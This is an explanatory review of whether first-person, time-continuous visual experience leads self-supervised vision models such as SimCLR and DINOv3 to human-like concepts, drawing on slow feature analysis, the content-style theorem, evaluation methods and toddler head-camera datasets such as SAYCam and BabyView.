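# Does human-like visual experience give AI systems human-like concepts?

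## What does it mean to say that human-like experience produces human-like concepts?

Self-supervised learning trains a computer vision system on images or video without labels from people. The system learns from a task that researchers build out of the images themselves, often recognising two different pictures as pictures of the same thing. What the system learns to group depends partly on which pictures someone decides go together. Researchers in machine learning and child development have therefore asked whether a system would learn to group things as people do if its pictures resembled what people see, which is first-person, continuous in time, and changes as the eyes, hands and body move.

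*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model that Meta trained largely on pictures from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. The training program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture, and the network learns to give matching outputs for them. If the picture shows a cup, one crop might contain the handle and some table, and another the rim and somebody's sleeve. All the crops come from one instant and one camera position, so none shows the far side of the cup.

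When a two-year-old turns a real cup in her hands, the handle swings out of sight, the dark inside comes into view, and her fingers cover part of the rim. The cup's outline changes a great deal while its colour hardly changes. Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026), in *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, put small cameras on the foreheads of ninety children aged 12 to 38 months and found that they handled one object for about 16 seconds at a time on average. They cite earlier estimates that toddlers spend a third to a half of their waking time handling objects.

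A learner that treats all crops of a photograph as one thing practices ignoring changes in position and size, whereas a learner that treats all the toddler's views of the cup as one thing practices ignoring which side faces her. The question is whether the two learners end up with different concepts.

### From views to a representation

A vision network represents each image as a long list of numbers (2,048 in one widely used design), called the network's representation of the image. Two images are similar to the network if their lists are similar. A view is one image or short clip of a scene, as the learner receives it.

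Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) described a widely copied training method called SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two views of each image by applying random changes, called augmentations. The two views form a positive pair, and training makes their representations more alike. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) lists typical augmentations: cropping to between 8% and 100% of the image, mirroring it half the time, and randomly shifting its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. *Growing to See* (2026), a paper on more efficient training, follows the public DINOv3 recipe and still combines crops with recolouring, greyscale and blur.

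Training on such pairs produces invariance, which means that a representation stays the same when some aspect of the input changes. Colour is the clearest case. Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone worked poorly. They suspect this is because crops of one photograph usually share a distribution of colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little about what the photograph shows. Recolouring the crops prevents this, but a network that gives a green tomato and its red copy the same representation has lost a difference that any cook relies on.

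Augmentations can also come from natural changes in what a learner sees over time. *Embodied vision for learning object representations* (2022) uses these changes, so that an object's rotation or a saccade (a fast jump of the eyes) serves the same purpose as a crop. A learner's view scheme is the rule for which views it should treat as belonging together. The Instagram model groups views that come from the same photograph. A toddler might group views seen a few seconds apart, though how far a child's brain follows any such rule is an empirical question.

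Chen and colleagues train their network by pushing down a number called a contrastive loss. It is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. For a positive pair of views *i* and *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

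Here $z_i$ is the vector that the network computes for view *i*. To get it, Chen and colleagues pass the network's representation of the view through a small extra network, which they discard after training. The function sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The top of the fraction is the score for view *i* and its true partner. The bottom is the sum of the scores for view *i* and every other view in the batch, including the partner and all the views of other images, which are called negatives. With 8,192 images in a batch, there are 16,382 negatives for each pair.

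The loss is therefore the score on a multiple-choice question in which the network must match one view to its partner among 16,383 candidates. A network that cannot distinguish the candidates gives each the same share of the total score, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 16,383, about 9.7. If the partner gets half of the total, the loss is 0.69, and it approaches zero as the partner's share approaches 100%. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. If the partner has similarity 0.9 and a negative has 0.5, the partner's score is about 1.5 times the negative's at a temperature of 1 and about 55 times at 0.1.

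Without negatives, a network could bring positive pairs together by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, 2023). Some methods prevent collapse without using negatives. In DINOv3, one copy of the network learns to match the outputs of a second, slowly changing copy on other crops of the same picture, and further adjustments keep the outputs spread out.

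Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the two sides of a pair share at least log N minus the loss in information, where N is the number of candidates. A network can therefore achieve a low loss only by keeping much of what the paired views have in common. What they have in common depends on how somebody paired them, since the formula doesn't refer to cups or any other kind of object. Several theorems make this dependence on pairing exact.

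The main alternative, masked prediction, needs no positive pairs. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides 75% of an image's patches and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels, with little or no augmentation.

### What counts as a concept

A concept here is a grouping that a system uses to treat different inputs as the same kind of thing.

Crops and turned views teach a learner to recognize the same cup, but they don't teach it that different cups are the same kind of thing, because they never pair one cup with another. InfoNCE even pushes two different cups in the same batch apart. Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, tested the obvious remedy of pairing different objects from the same category. They used Toybox, a collection of first-person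 videos of people turning toys and household objects by hand. A classifier built on the network named new objects correctly 69.1% of the time when positive pairs came from different objects of one category, and 73.8% of the time when pairs came from a single video of one object. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the negatives, which still included many images from the same category.

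That explanation does not cover a starker result. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) used DINO-style training, which has no explicit negatives, and paired crops from different photographs of the same category. They then tested whether the network could match parts across different objects of the same category, such as one animal's ear to another's. It succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 31.2% for a network trained on pairs of displaced crops from the same photograph. In these set-ups, at least, learning about individual objects taught networks more about categories than pairing different members of a category did.

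The word "uses" matters because a network can contain the information needed to sort cups from bowls without that information affecting anything the network does. The distinction has practical consequences for AI because people give instructions, and state what they value, in human concepts. "Keep the baby away from deep water" contains several concepts that nobody has defined exactly. A household robot whose grouping for "baby" or "deep" has different boundaries from the human one could follow the instruction according to its own groupings and still do harm, most likely in an unusual case that no one had thought to check.

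### Testing whether a concept is human-like

The most common test is the linear probe. Researchers freeze a trained network, compute its representations of labelled images, and fit a simple linear classifier to predict the labels. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new images. The test's weakness is that it relies on labels the network never had. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on video from children's head cameras, then fitted probes using frames from a set of about 58,000 that had been sorted by hand into 26 categories. A high score shows that a classifier given labels can separate cats from chairs using the network's representations, but not that the network had already grouped the cats together.

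A probe can also underestimate what a network has learned. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech and found that a linear classifier identified speech sounds from its representations with 64.6% accuracy, while a classifier with one extra layer reached 72.5%. The representations therefore contained information that the linear classifier couldn't use. A higher probe score also doesn't necessarily mean that the representations are better in every way. Sunagad and colleagues raised their probe score from 72.6% to 79.3% by adding eight small crops per image, but success at matching parts rose only from 31.2% to 32.0%.

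Odd-one-out judgements come closer to asking people which things they think go together. Participants look at three pictures and choose the one that does not belong. For the model, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as the odd one out. The score is how often the two choices agree. THINGS, a collection of object concepts described in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), includes pictures and psychological and brain data for such comparisons. The test records a choice but not the reason for it, so a person who sets a banana apart from two cups because it is food counts as agreeing with a model that does so because it is yellow. Researchers also sometimes reweight a model's features to fit the human choices before they compare models, which raises the worry in the subtitle of *Model-Behavior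 Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), that the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

Representational similarity analysis requires no fitting. In the version described in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), researchers compute how dissimilar each system's responses are to every pair of pictures, then check whether the two resulting tables rank the pairs in the same order. Because the method compares only these tables, it can compare a network with brain scans, electrode recordings from a macaque, or people's similarity judgements. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related method that also uses the pattern of similarities among inputs. Rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change the CKA value, but some other linear transformations can change it, as *Persistent Representational Misalignment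 Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) notes.

Measures of this family reduce a whole geometry to one number, which can be misleadingly high. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA depends on the ratio of features to samples and can indicate similarity that is not there. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compared how well different measures tell families of models apart, and found that stricter measures did this better than looser ones. A high score may also reflect only the coarse divisions among the test pictures, such as animals versus tools, without showing where the system would place a beaker among cups, glasses and vases.

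To compute a brain encoding score, researchers fit a regression that predicts recorded brain responses from a model's representations, then correlate its predictions with the responses to new pictures. The regression can use whichever mixture of features predicts best, so a model can score well even if most of what it represents has no counterpart in the brain. A high score for early visual areas may also reflect edges and textures and have little to do with concepts. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) reports that a model's central stage and the primary visual cortex differed clearly in how their populations of neurons were organised, but standard alignment measures did not detect the difference.

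Last, one can compare mistakes. Two observers who are each right on 80% of pictures will, by chance alone, be both right or both wrong on 68% of them, so researchers count only the agreement beyond that: agreement on 84% would earn a score of 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect. This is a demanding test, since a model can match human accuracy and still fail on entirely different pictures. It needs pictures hard enough that people get some wrong, however, and a shared mistake may be the picture's fault, as when blur hides the object from everybody. In its basic form the score also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. (Shape bias, a test of whether a system goes by outline or by texture, belongs with the evidence on infants' eyesight.)

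Because the tests have different weaknesses, saying that a model has human-like concepts means little unless we know which tests it passed.

### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

"Human-like experience produces human-like concepts" can mean any of the following.

- Sufficiency: a general-purpose learner that receives human-like views, and no other help, ends up with human-like concepts.
- Necessity: a learner that does not receive human-like views does not end up with human-like concepts.
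- Helpfulness: other things being equal, a learner that receives human-like views ends up with more human-like concepts, or gets there on less data.

If a learner received a childhood's worth of child-like video and still grouped things unlike a child, that would be evidence that human-like experience is not sufficient for human-like concepts. Nobody can run that experiment yet. Orhan and colleagues estimate that their recordings amount to about one week of visual experience, and that a two-and-a-half-year-old has had roughly a hundred times more, so a failure today might only mean that the learner had too little video. Successes are also hard to attribute to experience alone. Their best networks still relied on artificial recolouring, which no child undergoes, although they found that its effect on accuracy was rather small. Every network also has some inductive bias, meaning anything other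 than its data that favours some solutions over others. If only one very particular design succeeded on a child's video, much of the success would be due to the design.

The claim that human-like experience is necessary is easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. The counterexample would be a model that learned from views unlike a person's but agrees with people about as closely as they agree with one another, preferably on several of the tests above. Models like DINOv3 are good candidates. A defender of the claim can reply that people took the Instagram photographs DINOv3 learned from, standing at human height and pointing the camera at things they cared about, so its training data was partly human-like. This reply has some merit, but if any photograph taken by a person counts as a human-like view, hardly any existing model could refute the claim, and it becomes much less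 interesting. The version worth testing is that the views must be first-person, continuous and driven by a moving body.

The claim that human-like experience helps produce human-like concepts would be weakened if a controlled comparison replaced artificial views with human-like ones and the concepts became no more human-like. Sanyal and colleagues ran this kind of comparison, keeping the network, objects and augmentations fixed and changing only the source of the positive pairs, the views that the network learns to represent similarly. A linear probe classified new objects with 46.5% accuracy when both views came from a single frame, and 73.8% when they came from two frames of a video of the object turning in somebody's hand. Guessing would give about 8%. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the gap is far larger than the spread between runs.

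This is good evidence that such views help a network learn categories, but weaker evidence that they make its concepts human-like, because the score measures a probe's accuracy rather than agreement with people. The views also differed somewhat from a toddler's. Six of the seven videos used for each object show steady rotation about a fixed axis, whereas Pereira and colleagues found that toddlers show themselves a selective sample of the possible views. Training on a child's own recordings would remove that difference, but *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) points out that the candidate causes all occur together in raw video, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced the result. Nor would any result of this kind settle whether human-like views are necessary, since they could greatly help a learner with a few hundred toys while a model with a billion photographs manages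 without them.

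## Why do the views decide what a learner treats as the same?

The front and back of a cup can look less alike than the fronts of two different cups, so a learner that only compares pixels has no reason to group the two sides of one cup. A teacher could give it one by labelling both pictures. In the early 1990s, several researchers proposed using timing instead, which requires no labels. Whatever is in front of the eyes now was probably there a moment ago, so a learner could treat images that arrive close together as images of the same thing.

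Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, turned this idea into a learning rule for model neurons. In ordinary Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both of its ends are active together. Földiák's rule replaces the receiving neuron's present activity with a running average of its recent activity, called a trace. In its usual form the rule is

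$$\bar y(t) = (1-\delta)\,\bar y(t-1) + \delta\, y(t), \qquad \Delta w_j(t) = \alpha\,\bar y(t)\,\bigl(x_j(t) - w_j(t)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the neuron's activity, $\bar y$ its trace, $x_j$ the activity of input *j* and $w_j$ the strength of the connection from that input. The constant δ sets how fast the trace fades, and α sets how fast the neuron learns.

Suppose a neuron responds to a vertical line on the left of the image, and the line moves to the right. The neuron now responds only weakly, but its trace is still high, so its connections from the inputs on the right strengthen. After enough sweeps, it responds to the line in either place. Földiák's network became invariant to shifts in position in this way. Complex cells in the primary visual cortex are also invariant to such shifts.

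Rolls and Stringer (2001) explain in *Invariant object recognition in the visual system with error correction* that such a rule can work because visual input is continuous, so recent activity probably came from the object now in view. But if a spoon lies next to the cup, the trace that the cup leaves also strengthens connections from the spoon. Stringer, Rolls and Tromans (2007), in *Invariant object recognition with trace learning and multiple stimuli present during training*, call it a major challenge to explain how a learner could form separate representations of objects that appear together.

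### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, started from a goal instead of a rule for single connections. They looked for functions of the image whose outputs change as slowly as possible, an idea known as temporal slowness. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a mathematical sequel, states the problem as follows. Given an input signal $x(t)$, find functions $g_j$ with outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ that minimise

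$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot y_j^2 \rangle$$

subject to

$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_k\, y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for all } k < j.$$

The dot stands for the rate of change and the angle brackets for an average over time. Requiring a mean of zero and a variance of one rules out collapse, which here would be an output that never changes. The last constraint makes each feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so the second cannot copy the first, and it orders the features from slowest to fastest. Each output depends only on the current image, so a function can't become slow by averaging over past images. It has to extract something from each image that persists over time.

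Wiskott expects slow features to be useful because the light that falls on one receptor in the eye changes with the smallest eye movement, while the objects around us usually change over several seconds. A slow output computed from these fast signals therefore has a good chance of tracking the objects.

The objective doesn't refer to objects, though, and what the features ignore depends on what changes in the training stimulus. Wiskott and Sejnowski expected a network trained on moving patterns to learn invariance to position, and one trained on patterns of changing size to learn invariance to size. They found that the same network could learn invariance to position, size, rotation or contrast, and less successfully to illumination, depending only on the training stimulus. It generalised well to new objects after training on only a few. However, the objects were one-dimensional, and performance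 fell when the network had to learn several invariances at once, as is normal outside the laboratory.

Wiskott also worked out which outputs would be slowest if the input placed no limit on them. Over a recording of fixed length, with no conditions on how the output begins and ends, the slowest is half a cosine wave that runs from the first frame to the last. A function flexible enough to recognise every frame could produce this wave exactly. Its output would then show how much of the recording had passed, which doesn't require telling cups from shoes. So what a slowness learner finds depends on which functions it can compute as well as on its views.

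### Which thing lasts longest

An invented example shows how to calculate the dependence on views. Suppose every frame of a video has three properties, each with two equally common values: the room (kitchen or bedroom), the object (cup or shoe) and the pose (facing left or right). Each property keeps its value from one frame to the next with a fixed probability *q*, independently of the others, where *q* is 0.99 for the room, 0.95 for the object and 0.60 for the pose. On average, a room then lasts 100 frames, an object 20 and a pose 2.5.

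If we write the two values of a property as +1 and −1, the property has a mean of zero and a variance of one, as slow feature analysis requires. The product of its values in two neighbouring frames is +1 with probability *q* and −1 with probability 1 − *q*, so the correlation between neighbouring frames is 2*q* − 1. The average squared change from frame to frame, which serves as Δ here, is two minus twice that correlation, or 4(1 − *q*).

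| Property | Probability of staying the same | Correlation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Object | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Pose | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

A slowness learner that can learn only one feature learns the room. It groups a cup in the kitchen with a shoe in the kitchen, and separates both from the same cup in the bedroom. A blend of room and object would do worse than the room alone, because its correlation would lie between the object's 0.90 and the room's 0.98.

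With capacity for two features, the learner adds the object. With capacity for a third, it adds the product of room and object, which separates cups in the kitchen and shoes in the bedroom from the other two combinations. Nobody has a word for this distinction, but the learner represents it before the pose (which way the cup is facing) because its correlation is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.88, while that of the pose is 0.20.

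Pairing frames that are further apart does not help, because the object's correlation falls more than the room's. At ten frames apart, the room's correlation is about 0.82 and the object's is about 0.35.

Changing what is in view can lead the learner with one feature to learn the object. If a close crop hides the room, the object is the slowest property left, so the learner learns it. Carrying the object around also works, because the room then changes more often. If the room stayed the same with probability 0.90, its correlation would be 0.80, below the object's. But if gaze jumps about at random, so that the object stays the same with probability 0.5, the object's correlation is zero. Knowing which object is in view now then gives no information about which will be in view next, so identity provides no training signal. With the room hidden, the learner would learn the pose instead.

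Natural views therefore favour human object concepts only under two conditions. First, the object must stay in view longer than the other things the learner could represent, or the learner must have capacity left for it after representing the things that stay longer. Second, the object must persist across views more often than it would by chance. A child who carries a cup through the house and looks at it closely may well provide such views, whereas a child who looks around one kitchen from a high chair may mostly provide evidence about the kitchen.

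### Contrastive learning through time

Contrastive learning offered a way to apply the same principle with modern networks. *Contrastive Learning Through Time* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used existing contrastive methods but made positive pairs from video frames close together in time, without augmentations. *Embodied vision for learning object representations* describes the same preference for slow properties as an expected feature of this kind of training, and found that more numerous and more complex backgrounds made the object representations worse.

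Schneider and colleagues also found that when one object regularly appeared just before or after another, the network came to represent the two as more similar. People associate cups with saucers too, but they don't usually think a saucer is a kind of cup. A learner can't tell from closeness in time alone whether two objects are the same kind of thing or just associated.

Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022), in *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning*, tested how far time can replace augmentations. They used a simulated house where an agent plays with toys, a simpler simulation with grey toys on a blank background, and two collections of real first-person video, Toybox and CORe50. CORe50 shows 50 objects from ten categories, each filmed in eleven settings. The researchers made positive pairs from an image and an augmented copy of it, from successive views, or from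 successive views with an augmentation on the later one. Then they fitted a linear probe to name the categories of objects that the network had not trained on. These are the accuracies for the versions based on SimCLR:

| Source of positive pairs | Simulated house | Grey toys | Toybox | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 32.8% | 52.7% | 31.3% | 54.4% |
| Time only | 36.9% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
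| Time and augmentation | 53.7% | 62.1% | 37.8% | 61.0% |

Pairing successive views without augmentation helped in the simulations, but on both sets of real video it did worse than augmentation alone. Aubret and colleagues attribute the weak results to colour, which their successive views don't train the network to ignore. That would be the same shortcut that spoils training on crops without recolouring. Sanyal and colleagues' large gain from videos of turning objects is consistent with this explanation, because they kept their augmentations.

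Natural pairs were not sufficient in these experiments, but they clearly helped. Combining them with augmentation beat augmentation alone in all four settings, and it also did so for two other training methods. Aubret and colleagues leave open whether changes in daylight or shadows could replace recolouring.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the example with the three properties. They resampled the CORe50 videos to vary how long the same object stayed and how often its setting changed. Category accuracy was low when objects changed often and settings rarely, and high when objects stayed and settings changed. The more often the settings changed, the less a classifier could recover about the setting from the network's representation. In the simulated house, too, an agent that turned or changed rooms more often while holding a toy learned categories better, even when tested in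 unfamiliar houses. The agent moved on a fixed schedule with no visible hand, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than any claim about infants.

When the grey toys turned further between successive views, the network got better at recognising categories and worse at recognising individual toys. Aubret and colleagues conclude that fast rotation discards the details of particular objects and leaves the general shape that members of a category share. People can see both that something is a cup and that it is their own cup. A way of choosing views that produces human-like categories could therefore still lose part of what people know about objects.

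### The shared-content theorem

The examples so far suggest that a network keeps whatever its paired views have in common. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a precise version of this. They assume that hidden variables $z = (c, s)$ generate each image through a function $f$, and that the two views of a pair are

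$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

The variables in $c$, called content, are identical in both views, but the variables in $s$, called style, may differ. Style may depend on content, as the colour of an animal's coat might depend on its species.

The theorem also assumes that the function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so that each image corresponds to one setting of the hidden variables. The hidden variables must be continuous, and almost every combination of their values must be possible. Every style variable must change in some of the pairs, and when it does, it must be able to take any value close to its original one.

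Now take a smooth encoder $g$ with as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and train it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\bigr\rVert^2 - H\bigl(g(x)\bigr).$$

The expected squared distance penalises differences between the two views. The entropy $H$ rewards outputs that spread over the whole available range, which prevents collapse. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that any encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. So the encoder's output contains all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content reveals.

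The argument starts with an encoder that depends only on content. It can give both views the same output and still spread its outputs evenly, and no encoder can score better. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also match the views perfectly. Its output can't depend on style anywhere, because some pairs that differ in style would then get different outputs. Spreading the outputs evenly also forces the encoder to keep all of the content, because merging different contents would leave it short of the maximum entropy. As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE approaches the same objective, so the theorem helps explain why SimCLR works.

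The word "content" is a little misleading here, because the theorem defines it as what the views always share, regardless of meaning. If two views always share the kitchen, the kitchen is content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that whoever chooses the augmentation also implicitly chooses what counts as content and what counts as style.

Because the theorem holds only "up to an invertible map", the function $h$ can stretch some differences and squeeze others as long as it loses no information. A network could keep everything that distinguishes cups, bowls and shoes and still place a cup closer to a shoe than to a bowl. The theorem covers which information the network keeps, but odd-one-out tests and representational similarity analysis depend on how the network arranges that information. Even if a child's views shared exactly what human concepts are about, the theorem would not guarantee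 that a network trained on them would judge similarity as humans do.

Natural video also only roughly meets the theorem's assumptions. None of the three properties in the example is certain to stay the same from one frame to the next, so strictly speaking there is no content to recover. If we restrict the pairs to moments when one object stays in one room, room and object are both content, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Slow feature analysis is more informative here because it ranks properties even when none of them always persists.

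Invertibility fails whenever something is hidden from view. A cup with its handle turned away may look exactly like a small bowl, so the image does not determine which it is. Object identity is also discrete, while the theorem assumes continuous variables. And when a child leans forward, an object's size, position and shading in the image all change together, so the views may vary in fewer ways than the theorem requires. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps for artificial augmentations and add that the result holds only with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

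Their own experiments show how much the gaps can matter. On artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, the content was almost perfectly predictable from the learned representation. They then trained networks on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as teapots, hares and cows. When they made each pair by directly changing hidden variables such as position or hue, a linear classifier identified the kind of object every time. With small crops as the only augmentation, its accuracy was 14%, no better than guessing. The representation captured the background's hue perfectly but almost nothing about the object. Adding colour distortion to the same crops raised accuracy to 100%.

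The background's colour plays the same role in that failure as the room does in the example. Some of the small crops may also miss the object entirely.

The encoder's capacity also affected what it learned in these experiments. An encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of the content variables, and one with too many used the spare outputs to store some of the style, because that increases entropy.

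### Why crops of photographs work anyway

Crops can teach a network about backgrounds, so it is odd that training on them has produced such good object recognition. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, looked for the explanation in the photographs. Two crops from a picture of a living room might show a chair and a table, and training would then push the network to represent chairs and tables alike. In ImageNet, the collection researchers used most often, a picture usually shows one object near the centre. Two crops therefore tend to show parts of the same thing, because whoever took or selected the photograph has in effect already excluded the surroundings.

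To test this, Purushwalkam and Gupta used MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. They trained one network on 118,000 everyday scenes from the COCO collection, and another on 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO scenes along boxes that people had drawn. Then they tested how well a classifier could recognise objects cut out of a different collection, Pascal VOC. The network trained on single objects scored a mean average precision of 75.3 out of 100, and the one trained on whole scenes scored 71.9.

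On the uncut Pascal pictures, training on whole scenes did better instead, scoring 64.4 against 59.6 for single objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that surroundings help in this test, since a network that can't tell sofas from televisions will still do well if the two usually appear together. But they acknowledge that the cut-out objects contain far fewer pixels and less variety, which may have held back the network trained on them. They then tested uncut pictures that contained a table or a chair but not both. Training on single objects was again better, though only by 1.3 points. The evidence favours their explanation but isn't overwhelming.

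Even with well-centred photographs, training on crops produces some invariances better than others. Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how steadily the units best suited to a category kept responding to it while one aspect of the picture changed. MoCo v2 scored higher than a network trained on ImageNet's labels when something covered part of the object (84.2 against 80.9 out of 100), but lower when the viewpoint changed (85.2 against 89.5). This is expected, because crops remove parts of an object but never show another side of it.

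Video does show other sides of an object, so they also trained networks on pairs of frames at least 40 frames apart, with the usual augmentations. Compared with training on separate frames, this raised tolerance of changes in viewpoint from 81.6 to 83.9 and the score on cut-out objects from 70.9 to 72.2, but accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 30.3% to 29.3%. When they also followed individual regions through the video and paired each region with its later appearance, the score on cut-out objects rose to 75.9 and accuracy on ImageNet to 36.5%.

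That result fits the prediction that a learner gains more from seeing objects over time when its view excludes most of the scene. But the comparison doesn't include a network trained on the same regions without following them through time, so some of the improvement may come from looking at smaller parts of the picture. Cutting the COCO scenes into single objects had already added 3.4 points on the same test, without any video.

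## What does a young child actually see?

If a learner groups together whatever stays in view, then what stays in a child's view, and for how long, matters a great deal. To find out, researchers have children wear small cameras on a headband, hat or helmet that record egocentric video (video from the wearer's viewpoint).

### The recordings

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes video from three children who wore a camera for about two hours a week. Sam wore it from 6 to 30 months of age, Alice from 8 to 31 and Asa from 7 to 24. Sam lived near Adelaide in Australia, and the other two lived in the United States. All three mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had siblings at the time. Each family was meant to record twice a week, once at a fixed time and once at a random time, though most of Asa's sessions were between 7 and 10 in the morning. When a child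 refused to wear the camera, the family set it down nearby, so some of the videos aren't from the child's point of view. Sullivan and colleagues give the total as more than 415 hours in one place and well over 500 in another. The hours for each child in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (2025) add up to 499.

BabyView is larger and sharper than SAYCam. For *The BabyView dataset* (2024), Long, Sparks and colleagues mounted a GoPro camera upright on a child's safety helmet so that one frame could include both a parent's face and the toy in the child's hands. The camera's view spans 100 degrees vertically and 75 horizontally, and its motion sensors record head movements. SAYCam's camera had a wide view that covered less vertically and often missed the hands. The paper's first version described 493 hours of video from 28 families and a preschool classroom. The 2025 revision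 describes 868 hours from 31 families, with children aged 5 months to 3 years. The BabyView Project's *Dataset* page now lists a second release of 1,428 hours, and the team expects to keep recording into 2027.

These families are not typical either. In 24 of the 31, at least one parent has a graduate degree, and 22 live in California.

Most egocentric video shows what adults see. Ego4D, a standard collection in computer vision, has 3,670 hours from 931 adults, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026) has 10,124 hours from 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads while they worked. The children's collections have few wearers but more hours from each.

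| Collection | Wearers | Hours | Hours per wearer | Total in 11-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3 children | 499 | 166 | 45 |
| BabyView, first release | 31 children | 868 | 28 | 79 |
| Ego4D | 931 adults | 3,670 | 4 | 334 |

The last column uses the BabyView Project's conversion, which counts 4,000 hours as one year of a child's experience, or about 11 waking hours a day. On that basis, Sam's 221 hours come to 20 waking days spread over two years, about 3% of his waking life in that period. The average child in BabyView's first release recorded two and a half days.

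By the age of two and a half, a child awake for 11 hours a day has seen about 20 times as much as all of SAYCam contains, and 45 times as much as Sam's recordings contain. Both gaps are smaller than the hundredfold gap Orhan and colleagues estimated, but nobody has recorded more than a small part of what any child saw.

The recordings aren't a random sample of the child's experience, since parents choose when to switch the camera on, can delete footage, and leave out bath time. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, tried to close the gaps with fixed cameras in 15 homes, which recorded 17 infants for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. They found that sparse sampling missed the vocabulary particular to each household, and it may well miss the objects too. But fixed cameras don't record the child's own view, so they can't replace head-mounted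 cameras.

### A few objects, very often

In *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017) counted the objects in view at 147 mealtimes of eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. They took one video frame every five seconds, 5,775 in all, and four people each named up to five objects in every frame. These people used 745 different object names. Seven of the names accounted for 33% of all the objects reported, and each of the seven was used in more than 1,000 frames. Over three quarters of the names were used in 25 frames or fewer. Tables, shirts, chairs and bowls were among the most common objects.

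Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, repeated the count on BabyView's 868 hours, across all activities. They ran an object detector on 3.16 million frames, one per second of video, and looked only for things named by 288 common early words. The distribution was again extremely uneven, with chairs and toys in view very often and penguins hardly ever. In a check of 100 frames, about 71% of the detections were correct, and the detector found about 81% of the objects people had marked. Such errors could easily distort the figures for rare objects but are unlikely to explain why chairs are so common.

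In both studies, children tend to learn the names of frequently seen objects earlier. But Yang and colleagues found that visual frequency no longer predicted the age of learning once they accounted for how often people say the word and how concrete it is. Families that own many chairs also talk about chairs, so these data can't separate the influence of seeing an object from that of hearing its name, or show that seeing it often helps a child form the concept.

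Frame counts also don't show how long an object stays in view at a time. A cup that appears in a tenth of all frames might have stood on the table through one long meal or come briefly into view hundreds of times. A learner that pairs neighbouring frames learns much more from the long meal. The counts also don't show how many different cups the child saw, because the coders labelled all of them "cup".

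*Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (2022) reports that 87 mealtimes of 14 infants lasted 11 minutes on average. Clerkin and colleagues' mealtimes averaged only three and a half minutes, but even that is long for a learner that pairs frames a second apart. The kitchen, the table and the bowl may all stay in view throughout a meal, in which case timing does little to help the learner separate them.

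But the infant sat in a high chair at only 16 of Clerkin and colleagues' 147 mealtimes. The rest were on the floor, in restaurants, in somebody's arms and elsewhere. If the same bottle is used in all these places, the setting changes while the object stays the same. Aubret and colleagues' networks learned categories best under that condition.

The recordings still cover a narrow range of places. SAYCam's coders used a list of locations that were mostly rooms of a house, with a single tag, "off property", for much of the world outside it. This is partly due to how the video is collected, since researchers ask families to record at home for BabyView's main collection.

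### From faces to hands

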